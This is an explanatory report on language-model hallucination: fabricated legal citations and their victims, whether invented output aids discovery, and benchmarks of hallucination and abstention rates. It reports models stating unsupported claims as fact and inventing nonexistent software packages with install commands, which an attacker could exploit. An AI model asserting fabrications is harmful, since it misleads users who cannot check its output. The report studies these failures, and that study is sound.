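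Public use of language models revealed how people behave when they have such a tool. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawyer in *Flycatcher* who put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. After the court questioned him about the brief, he submitted two more documents with false citations. A laboratory test of the model would have exposed the invented cases, but it probably would not have shown that a lawyer would trust AI to check AI even after a warning.

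Liu and colleagues also took the error types for their benchmark from real filings, and the growing number of cases gave courts a reason to write new rules. Public errors therefore probably led to some remedies sooner and made them better suited to real use. This is evidence that the errors helped, but not that they were necessary, since a careful trial with a few hundred lawyers might have taught the same lessons with less harm. Learning from public errors also doesn't justify skipping tests before release.

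The harm has often fallen on people who did not choose the risk. In *Flycatcher*, the judge entered a default judgment against the client in February 2026 because of its lawyer's filings. In October, the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled the winning party's arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that do not exist. Judges and opposing lawyers also spend time looking for cases that were never decided.

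People without a lawyer make up the largest group, with 885 of the 1,492 US entries. Willison quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the register at Stanford, as saying it is no wonder they depend on free or cheap AI tools when most can't afford a lawyer. These litigants are also the least able to check the output. Liu and colleagues point out that litigants without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage. These errors may lead to better tools for future users, but they won't help someone who has already lost a case.

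The stepping-stone argument can also become an excuse. *AI Hallucinations Are a Feature, Not a Bug* places the responsibility for checking on the user, who must decide how far to trust each answer. This is reasonable for a lawyer, who has a professional duty to check and access to the records, but much less so for a tenant fighting an eviction with a free chatbot. Making users responsible for every error also gives developers less reason to prevent them. Legal liability could restore that incentive. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a Munich court held Google directly liable in May 2026 for harmful hallucinations in its AI search summaries, but one news site's account of one ruling is weak evidence of a trend.

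Finally, the argument depends on people noticing the errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* warns that if AI is right often enough, people may stop checking it. Hicks describes a similar shift in legal work, where even the strongest models sometimes make concessions their client didn't need to make, or rely on decisions that courts have set aside. These mistakes look like ordinary legal writing and cite real cases. An invented case can embarrass a lawyer and make the news, but a needless concession may lose the case without anyone tracing the loss to the software. If public embarrassment drives improvement, it will do least to fix the errors that are hardest to see.

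## Whether false output can be a source of discovery

According to the stepping-stone argument, hallucinations are faults that people learn from to build better systems. Another defence is that the invented output is itself valuable, because a model uses the same ability to invent a court case as to suggest a new drug or theorem. If so, training that removes hallucination will make models worse at discovery.

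Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called hallucinations a good thing because he sees creativity as GPT's strength. Bown objects in *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong* that people can be creative without getting all their facts wrong. Rodríguez Álvarez (2026) partly agrees with Altman in *Hallucination as a Feature, not a Defect*, arguing that developers who treat every hallucination as a defect also suppress a model's ability to connect distant subjects.

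This is partly true. A model that only repeated its training text would never make up a birthday or suggest a new experiment, because both require going beyond that text. But it doesn't follow that the model has to present such output as fact.

### Bold guesses and refutation

Defenders of hallucination often borrow from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances when people make bold guesses and then try to refute them. No number of observations can prove a general law, but one counterexample can refute it. A bold guess rules out a lot, so it is easy to refute if it is false. "This drug may affect some patients" is hard to refute and tells a doctor little, whereas "this drug halves the length of the illness" is bold. Applied to language models, the argument has four premises:

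1. Knowledge grows when people propose claims that go beyond the evidence and discard those that fail a test.
2. Language models produce such claims cheaply and in large numbers.
3. Something can refute the false claims before anyone relies on them.
4. Methods that stop hallucination would also stop the useful guesses.

On Popper's view, a guess can come from a dream, an analogy or a random process, so a language model is an acceptable source too. But the third premise holds only in some settings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers filed their brief before anyone refuted the invented cases it cited.

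A false statement can be easy to refute and still be useless. A lawyer who discovers that a cited case doesn't exist still needs a real one, and someone who rules out 10 September as a birthday has 364 dates left. Refuting a scientific hypothesis usually teaches more, because the hypothesis follows from a theory about how something works, and its failure counts against that theory.

### Proposing and asserting

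If a model helping a cancer researcher outputs the sentence "Compound A slows the growth of leukaemia cells," the sentence could be a proposal, which puts the claim forward as worth testing, or an assertion, which puts it forward as true.

Suppose a model writes that a compound affects cell growth. If the sentence appears under the heading "Hypotheses to test", a researcher can compare the growth of treated and untreated cell cultures. If the compound has no effect, the hypothesis was wrong, but it was not a hallucination, because the model did not present it as fact. If the sentence appears in a summary of published findings and no source supports it, it is a hallucination, even if experiments later show that it is true.

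The words are the same in both cases, so a filter that checks only the sentence can't distinguish them. A list of hypotheses can also contain hallucinations. Suppose the model adds that a 2019 trial found the same effect in mice, but no such trial took place. This fabrication might persuade the researcher to test compound A before better candidates.

A developer could therefore remove hallucination without removing conjecture, by changing only how a model presents claims it can't support. But existing methods might also make the model less likely to produce unusual ideas at all.

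### The generate-and-check loop

Several successful research systems combine a model that proposes with a verifier that rejects. The loop works like this:

1. People state the problem and what a candidate must do to count as a solution.
2. The model generates many candidates.
3. The verifier rejects the failures and may score the rest.
4. Software puts the best candidates, or a report of what went wrong, into the next prompt.
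5. The loop repeats, and people use only candidates that passed.

If each candidate independently has a probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of n candidates is right is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With p = 0.1%, this is 63% for 1,000 candidates and 99% for 5,000. LeCun's argument that long answers are likely to contain an error uses the same calculation.

Correct candidates are useful only if the verifier can pick them out. Suppose 100 of 100,000 candidates are correct. A verifier that accepts all 100 and 1% of the wrong ones also lets through 999 wrong candidates, so only about 9% of what it accepts is correct. If it accepts only one in 100,000 wrong candidates, that share rises to about 99%.

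FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, had a nearly perfect verifier. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three points on a line. A language model wrote short programs for choosing points, and other software ran each program and checked the result, so a failed program wasted only computing time. In eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points, the best set had 512 points, compared with 496 for the previous record. A computer can check this set by going through its 130,816 pairs of points and confirming that the third point on each pair's line is not in the set.

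AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies a similar loop to longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. Anyone can check the new formulas by multiplying them out.

In protein design, "hallucination" is a technique. In 2021, David Baker's group at the University of Washington and its collaborators started with random chains of amino acids and a neural network that predicts a protein's shape. The network's predictions for random chains were blurred. A program changed each chain step by step, favouring changes that made the prediction sharper, until the network predicted a definite shape. The researchers had bacteria produce 129 of the designs. Of these, 27 formed stable proteins whose measurements fitted the predicted shapes, and detailed structures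 of three closely matched the predictions.

The network had also predicted a definite shape for the other 102 designs, so its predictions alone were a weak verifier and the researchers still needed laboratory tests. These designs are not hallucinations as defined here, because the researchers treated them as candidates until they had tested them.

*Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes similar work in other fields. LLM-SR proposes equations, evaluates them and uses the results to refine the next ones. Evo, a model trained on the genomes of microbes and the viruses that infect them, generated gene-editing complexes that worked in laboratory tests.

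### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a verifier can check both an answer and the argument for it. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, rejects a proof unless every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results from an internal model, which also translated each argument into Lean.

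A much larger release followed on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation that gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, and that OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data.

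OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

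These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this is a minimum, because nobody could have reviewed the rest so quickly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

A Lean proof also needs some human checking. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. For example, if the formal version mistakenly assumes that a number is both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about that number, because anything follows from a contradiction.

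A less drastic case is OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Verifying a result in code therefore does not always verify the written explanation that comes with it.

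### Whether less hallucination means less creativity

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested the fourth premise on open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They expected methods that reduce hallucination to reduce creativity as well, and they compared three:

- Chain of Verification has the model draft an answer, write questions that check the draft, answer them and revise.
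- DoLa compares the prediction from an early layer of the network with the final one and favours tokens that gained probability in between.
- Retrieval here drew on a collection of programming tutorials, documentation and code.

One benchmark had 199 programming problems, each with about 30 human solutions and a growing list of forbidden techniques. The "divergent" score is the share of techniques in the model's program that none of the human solutions used. The other benchmark required stories that met up to 39 constraints and measured how rarely the stories repeated short sequences of words. The table shows approximate changes in divergent scores relative to the same models without the method.

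| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | −3% to +12.5% | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | −2.5% to +3%, mostly below zero | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | Not tested |

Scores for correct programs and for coherent stories that met the constraints barely changed. Chain of Verification usually raised divergent scores, so the fourth premise fails as a general rule. DoLa fits the premise better, though most of its effects were small. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues suggest that DoLa suppresses early layers that contribute to creative output. When they strengthened the layers most closely linked to creativity, divergent scores rose in some models and correctness did not fall.

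The study did not measure how much each method reduced hallucination in these tests, so it can't show how much creativity is lost for a given reduction. The divergent score for programs also doesn't depend on whether the program works, so a novel program that fails can score as well as one that solves the problem.

Rodríguez Álvarez, a secondary-school student in Spain, tested whether a system of several models could turn speculation into useful hypotheses. Over eight rounds, one model proposed ideas, another criticised them using web searches, and a third condensed the criticism for the next round. He compared this system with a direct prompt, with a model that revised its own answer, and with versions of the system that lacked one component. He ran each procedure ten times on each of three tasks, 180 runs in total. Two of the tasks were the same desalination problem with different random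 seeds, and the third was about deadlock in parliament.

The table gives average shares of the hypotheses in a run. A valid hypothesis had to be feasible, logically possible, specific and not a near-duplicate.

| Procedure | Feasible | Valid | Valid and highly novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 68% | 41% | 14% |
| Self-revision | 95% | 66% | 66% |
| Full system | 94% | 44% | 44% |
| Without web search | 94% | 41% | 41% |
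| Without the condensing step | 97% | 50% | 47% |
| Without prompts to take unusual perspectives | 100% | 56% | 56% |

Direct prompting was among the weakest methods on most measures, but the full system did worse than simple self-revision on validity. The full system also used far more computation than direct prompting, which may explain part of its advantage.

Nearly every valid hypothesis from the other procedures passed the novelty test, so the test did little to separate those procedures. It measured how far a hypothesis's vocabulary differed from that of the simpler procedures, not whether the idea was new to science. One example from the full system used cyclopentane to trap water in crystals that exclude salt, a method engineers had already studied for years.

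A language model also rated feasibility, and nobody tested the hypotheses in a laboratory. The scores therefore show that an automatic judge gave the proposals higher scores after criticism and revision. Rodríguez Álvarez himself concludes that the results don't show hallucination to be useful on its own.

### A switch for invention

Georgia Tech's *In Defense of AI Hallucinations* (2024) summarises a column in which Steven Levy of *Wired* argued that people should celebrate hallucinations as prompts for human creativity. Santosh Vempala and others think developers could instead let users turn invention on for brainstorming and off for questions of fact.

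The temperature setting doesn't label any of a model's output as a guess. Even at the lowest temperature, a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday can still state the date to which it assigns the highest probability.

Instructions come closer to working as a switch for guessing. GPT-5-mini, which abstained on most of the plain SimpleQA questions, answered nearly all of them when told to guess, so its usual caution had not removed its ability to guess. The switch worked less well for turning guessing off, since the model still gave more wrong answers than right ones to the plain questions. Guessing an existing fact is also different from proposing something nobody knows.

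To test a switch between factual and inventive modes properly, researchers could train one copy of a model to assert only what it can support and leave another copy unchanged. In factual mode, the trained copy should give far fewer wrong answers than the unchanged copy and keep most of the correct ones. In inventive mode, it should solve as many problems as the unchanged copy in the same number of attempts. The inventive problems should have answers that can be checked reliably, such as finding large cap sets or writing proofs in Lean.

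The researchers should also test conversations in which a user asks for hypotheses and then for a summary of what is known. If the model presents one of its own hypotheses as a finding in the summary, the switch has failed. Neither creativity study included such a test.

### When checking is slow or costly

A generate-and-check loop needs a clear criterion for success and a verifier that rarely accepts wrong candidates and is fast enough to keep up with generation. The cap set problem meets these conditions, but most research does not. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents the company's attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

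The October release shows how quickly a backlog can build up. If 42% of the 372 groups have a main result in Lean, about 216 do not. One referee spending two weeks on each would need more than eight years to check them, whereas the model averaged about three hours of computing per result. Poor writing makes checking even slower. A mathematician at Monash University writes in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems incomprehensible.

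When experts can't keep up, people may turn to weaker verifiers. The same mathematician asked ChatGPT about the release, and its output labeled at least one high-profile result a serious hallucination. That is a reason to check the result more closely, but another language model's output can't settle whether a proof is correct.

The alternative is to wait until a result has been checked before releasing it. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until it is convinced the proof is correct. The committee is treating the proof as a proposal, but OpenAI had already announced the result as fact.

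In medicine, a clinical trial can take years and put patients at risk. If a laboratory can test only ten compounds a year, a thousand more suggestions will help only if someone can rank them better than chance. Otherwise, plausible but wrong suggestions will take the place of better ones. Most people who ask a chatbot a factual question have no ready way to check the reply, and they want an answer rather than a hypothesis to test.

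## Whether hallucination has fallen as capability has risen

Published hallucination rates don't settle how often chatbots are wrong, or whether newer models are wrong less often, because they range from about 1% to over 80%. Three 2026 tests of the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gave rates of about 2%, 9% and 86%.

The lowest figure comes from a test in which models are asked for a number missing from a long document. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* reports that GPT-5.5 handled 98.1% of these questions correctly. The middle figure comes from Vectara, a company that has models summarise documents and checks the summaries against them. CodingFleet, a vendor's blog, lists GPT-5.5 at 9.3% on Vectara's May 2026 leaderboard. The highest figure comes from AA-Omniscience, where models answer hard factual questions from memory.

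### What the rates measure

The first two tests supply a document, so the model needs little knowledge of the subject. Results also vary widely between tests without one. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's hallucination rate of about 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, where models write long answers on a range of topics. On the paper's own benchmark, HalluHard, the GPT-5 models averaged between 65% and 85% without web search. Both tests mainly count individual claims, but LongFact covers topics that many websites describe, while HalluHard's questions cover subjects such as little-known research papers and require a source for every factual claim.

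The ranking of models also changes from test to test. On CodingFleet's list, the small GPT-5.4 Mini has a lower hallucination rate (5.5%) than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (12.0%). HKU Business School's *Beware AI's Tall Tales* ranked two versions of GPT-5 first and second among 37 models in a Chinese-language test, yet GPT-5's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was over 80%.

Part of the explanation is that tests divide by different totals. In the April 2026 edition of *AA-Omniscience*, a test run by the company Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 got 57% of questions right and had a net score (right minus wrong) of 20, so it must have got about 37% wrong. The remaining 6% were partly correct answers and abstentions. The company divides the wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, which gives a rate of 86% (37/43). This rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it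 doesn't produce the right answer. Dividing the wrong answers by the total of right and wrong answers instead gives about 39%.

GPT-5.5's 86% hallucination rate is a share of the questions it did not answer correctly, while its 57% accuracy is a share of all questions. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, which is about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. The blog Live in the Future divided 86% by 57% and mistakenly concluded that the model gives about 1.5 confident wrong answers for every correct one.

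### A worked comparison

As before, c and e are the shares of all questions that a model answers correctly and wrongly. Partly correct answers and abstentions make up the rest. AA-Omniscience then has two main measures besides accuracy:

net score = 100 × (c − e)

hallucination rate = e/(1 − c)

On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. These figures imply that the model answered about 59% of all questions correctly and about 5% wrongly.

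Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it got 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrong. Wrong answers made up about 69% of the 32% of questions that it didn't get right. The table includes these calculated values, and its first three rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Measure | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 59% | 68% |
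| Wrong, out of all questions | 5% | 22% |
| Partly correct or no answer, out of all questions | 37% | 10% |
| Wrong, out of all responses that were not correct | 11% | 69% |
| Wrong, out of right and wrong answers together | 7% | 24% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Because Artificial Analysis rounds its published figures, the 69% could be anywhere from about 65% to 73%. Gemini 4 Carbon made fewer errors whichever measure we use, but the gap is about sixfold by one and between three- and fourfold by another. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, however, so it may be the better choice for someone who can check the answers.

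A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Models of that size on the March list got only 4–7% of the questions right. If MiniCPM5-1B is similar, it got its 1% by leaving nearly everything unanswered. The others of that size had rates of 67–97%, so being small doesn't by itself make a model abstain.

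Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate on the November list, at 4%. It isn't among the top three by net score, so its score is at most 46. A score that low with so few wrong answers means it got fewer than half of the questions right.

### A year of AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience began in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and science. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous and easy ones, partly by trying them on leading models (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). One question asks for the energy content of a ton of coal coke to one decimal place. Models get no search tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident. Another language model grades the answers.

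In Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of questions correctly but had a lower hallucination rate, 26%. Artificial Analysis concluded that knowing a lot does not guarantee a low hallucination rate.

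The best net score then rose quickly, from 33 in March and April 2026 (Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 44 in September (GPT-6 Astra). Gemini 4 Carbon reached 54 in November, though that score isn't directly comparable because version 1.1 of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy. Removing them lowered most models' scores, according to Artificial Analysis, so an easier test can't explain the higher figure.

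There is little sign that developers raised their scores by training on the 600 questions that Artificial Analysis made public. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated, and the public scores averaged 0.2 points lower. This doesn't rule out training on similar questions, which could raise scores on both sets.

When AA-Omniscience launched, general capability was a poor guide to a model's scores on it. Jackson and colleagues compared those scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and other skills. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but badly on AA-Omniscience, while Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse. Artificial Analysis has since added AA-Omniscience to the index, so later comparisons need more care. Improving on AA-Omniscience now also raises a model's index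 score, even if its other results stay the same.

### Knowing more and abstaining more

A model can make fewer errors either by learning more answers or by abstaining more often when it lacks them. The definitions above let us separate these two effects, because

e = (1 − c) × hallucination rate

The first factor falls when the model knows more, and the second falls when it abstains more often on questions it can't answer correctly. The table applies this to successive models from OpenAI and Google, using the original question set. The GPT-5.5 figures come from the April list, and the others come from the March 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The wrong-answer column is calculated from these figures.

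| Model | Correct, out of all questions | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of responses that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41% | 49% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 32% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 45% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 50% |

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, wrong answers fell from 49% to 37% of all questions. The whole improvement came from GPT-5.5 answering more questions correctly, since on the rest it was slightly more likely than GPT-5 to give a wrong answer. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy barely changed, but wrong answers fell by almost half because the newer model abstained more.

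Progress wasn't steady either. GPT-5.1 made far fewer errors than GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 lost most of that gain. Compared with GPT-5.1, it gave more right answers, but the increase in wrong answers was about twice as large.

The hallucination rate can rise even when the number of errors falls. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had a net score of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%, so it got about 31% of all questions wrong. On the same questions in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 43 and an accuracy of 67%, so it got about 24% wrong. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate rose from about 48% to 73% because the newer model had far fewer questions left on which it could abstain. Those questions may also have been the most likely to draw a guess, because the model had learned something about the subject but not the exact answer.

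### Getting the subject right but the details wrong

Larger models should do better on factual questions, because they can store more of their training data. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 25 models with questions about people, businesses, paintings and other entities picked at random from Wikidata, a public database. Each question asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three specific facts, such as the actor Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children.

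Software first compares the response with a reference description to check whether it describes the right entity. If the entity is right, other programs check the three facts. The entity-level error rate is the share of attempted answers that fail to describe the right entity. The fact-level error rate is the share of the three facts that a response gets wrong, counting only responses about the right entity.

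The average entity-level rate fell from 55% for the models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 12% for the larger commercial ones, while the fact-level rate fell only from about 52% to 27%. Large models therefore usually identify an entity correctly but still often get details about it wrong. This fits the statistical argument about rare facts, since a person's occupation usually appears in more documents than the names of their children.

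The fact-level rate overstates hallucination because Robertson and colleagues count a missing fact as incorrect. A biography that doesn't mention children, for example, contains no false statement about them. The software also makes mistakes; its decisions matched those of human judges 79% of the time at the entity level and 88% at the fact level.

Comparing individual models again separates the effect of knowing more from the effect of abstaining more. GPT-4.1 mini and the larger GPT-4.1 both attempted nearly every question, so abstention can't explain why the larger model made fewer errors. It described the wrong entity in 11% of its attempts, compared with 22% for the smaller model, and got fewer facts wrong.

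GPT-5-mini had an even lower entity-level hallucination rate, 8%, but it declined half of the questions. As a result, only about 46% of all its responses described the right entity, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1 mini. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described the right entity in 38.8% of responses. Gemma hardly ever abstained and described the wrong entity in 59% of responses. Llama described the wrong entity in only 30%, because it abstained on most of the questions for which it didn't describe the right entity.

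### Asking about things that do not exist

Questions about invented things test abstention more directly, since there are no facts about them to recall. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 fictitious terms and entities, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Battle for Wagner". They kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. They then asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated. The hallucination rate is the share of all responses that don't abstain.

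Models did better when the question raised the possibility that the thing it named didn't exist. The six models that Jung and Gonen tested on the full set failed 16% of questions asking directly whether something existed, but 33% of questions asking what it meant. A model may therefore detect that a name is unfamiliar and still explain it when the question assumes it is real.

The table gives simple averages over the four kinds of question and two subsets of the benchmark, calculated from Jung and Gonen's results.

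| Family | Parameters | Responses that did not abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 13% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 9% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 7% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 18% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 8% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 22% |

The Qwen3 models improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but the largest one did worse than the 4-billion-parameter model. The larger Llama model also did much worse than the smaller one. Making a model larger therefore doesn't reliably make it better at abstaining, though two families are too few to establish a general pattern.

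Low hallucination rates on this test can also reflect indiscriminate caution. The models that abstained most on fictitious concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Jung and Gonen also examined 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 included false or invented information about something related.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 impossible programming requests. Some were impossible in principle, such as counting the distinct items in a stream of any length with a fixed amount of memory. Others named software packages or features that didn't exist. The models produced code or claims with no basis in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%.

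The benefit of size depended on the kind of request. The table compares models of up to 7 billion parameters with models of at least 80 billion.

| Request | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle or contradictory | 84% | 32% |
| Plausible packages and features that do not exist | 88% | 61% |

The largest model, with 671 billion parameters, invented details for all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. For one of them, "dotenv-vault-lite", it gave an installation command, configuration options and a security tip. An attacker who registers such a name can get malicious code onto the computer of anyone who follows the instructions.

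The rows may differ because a model can infer that a task is impossible by applying general principles that appear in many textbooks. No principle determines whether somebody has published a package called "dotenv-vault-lite", so, as with birthdays, the model must either have learned the answer or look it up. Looking it up is easy here because public registries list the packages.

Wording also affected how often models invented content. They caught misspelled package names 86% of the time but invented content for correctly spelled fictional ones 94% of the time. Presenting a task as routine work instead of asking a question raised the rate by 21 percentage points. Models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that could be satisfied, so they had plenty of room to become more cautious.

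These rates include responses in which the model warned that a package might not exist and then used it anyway, but about two-thirds of the hallucinations came with no warning. The study covers only open models, so it doesn't establish how often the leading commercial systems would hallucinate packages.

### Longer conversations and web search

HalluHard tests something closer to professional use, with 950 opening questions on law, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims. A judging program then looks up each source, reads its full text where possible and checks whether it supports the claim.

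Outside programming, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims whose source doesn't exist or doesn't support them. For programming, it is the share of responses that use an invented package, function or similar item. A true claim attributed to the wrong paper counts as a hallucination, which is stricter than checking only whether the claim is true. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judging program agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, and the two reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

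Larger models did better, and so did newer ones. Without web search or extended reasoning, the average rate was 85% for GPT-5-nano, 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5. The rate for the newer GPT-5.2 was 59%. In Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the rate fell from 80% for Haiku to 66% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. These figures date from February 2026 and don't cover later models such as GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

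Reasoning before answering reduced hallucination in some models, but more reasoning didn't always reduce it further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% with low effort, 34% with medium effort and 26% with high effort. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every level, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Fan and colleagues note that models tended to write longer, more detailed answers as effort rose, which gave them more chances to make errors.

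Results for short answers on AA-Omniscience are similar. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting increased its correct answers from 38% to 44% of all questions, but also increased its wrong answers from 38% to 45%. This made the model answer more often without improving its net score.

Web search lowered the average hallucination rate on HalluHard from 54% to 38% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and from 60% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.5. On research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6%, but the share that the cited source failed to support fell only from 74% to 52%. Fan and colleagues suggest that this second share stayed high partly because many papers are PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

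Search didn't help everywhere. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on programming rose from 26% to 29%, and GPT-5.2's on law rose from 34% to 36%. These increases may be too small to mean much, but they count against the idea that search solves the problem.

In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more readily on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. They suggest that an obscure work leaves enough of a trace in the training data to prompt a guess, but too little to support a correct answer. If so, a model that learns a little about many more subjects could guess more often, which might help explain why some larger models have high hallucination rates.

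### What developers report

Developers publish their own hallucination rates, but they choose the tests and the comparisons. The best-known case of newer models hallucinating more comes from OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 16% for the older o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. It reported accuracy of 47%, 59% and 36% respectively. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct claims and more false ones.

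Independent results support this account. On AA-Omniscience, o3 got 38% of questions right and 54% wrong, compared with 35% and 45% for o1. It gave slightly more correct answers than o1, but its errors rose by more. The smaller o4-mini did worse than both, with 25% right and 60% wrong. Since OpenAI published the unfavourable PersonQA figures itself, selective reporting isn't a good reason to doubt them.

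When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the model's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and with reasoning, about 80% less likely than o3's. The test used prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, with web search available, so these figures are more relevant to everyday use than results from deliberately difficult questions. But they are relative reductions, so they don't show how often GPT-5 is wrong, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the prompts are private.

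OpenAI's claim and GPT-5's 82% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience can both be true. Most everyday questions are about well-documented subjects, and search can supply many of the facts a model lacks. AA-Omniscience excludes easy questions and doesn't allow search, and its hallucination rate counts only the questions the model didn't answer correctly.

### What the comparisons can show about cause

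More capable models make fewer errors on most of these tests, but this doesn't establish that greater capability caused the improvement. Developers usually change a model's size, training data, reward and reasoning procedure together, so a comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 measures the combined effect. We can see which behaviour changed by splitting the result into knowledge and abstention, but not which part of training changed it.

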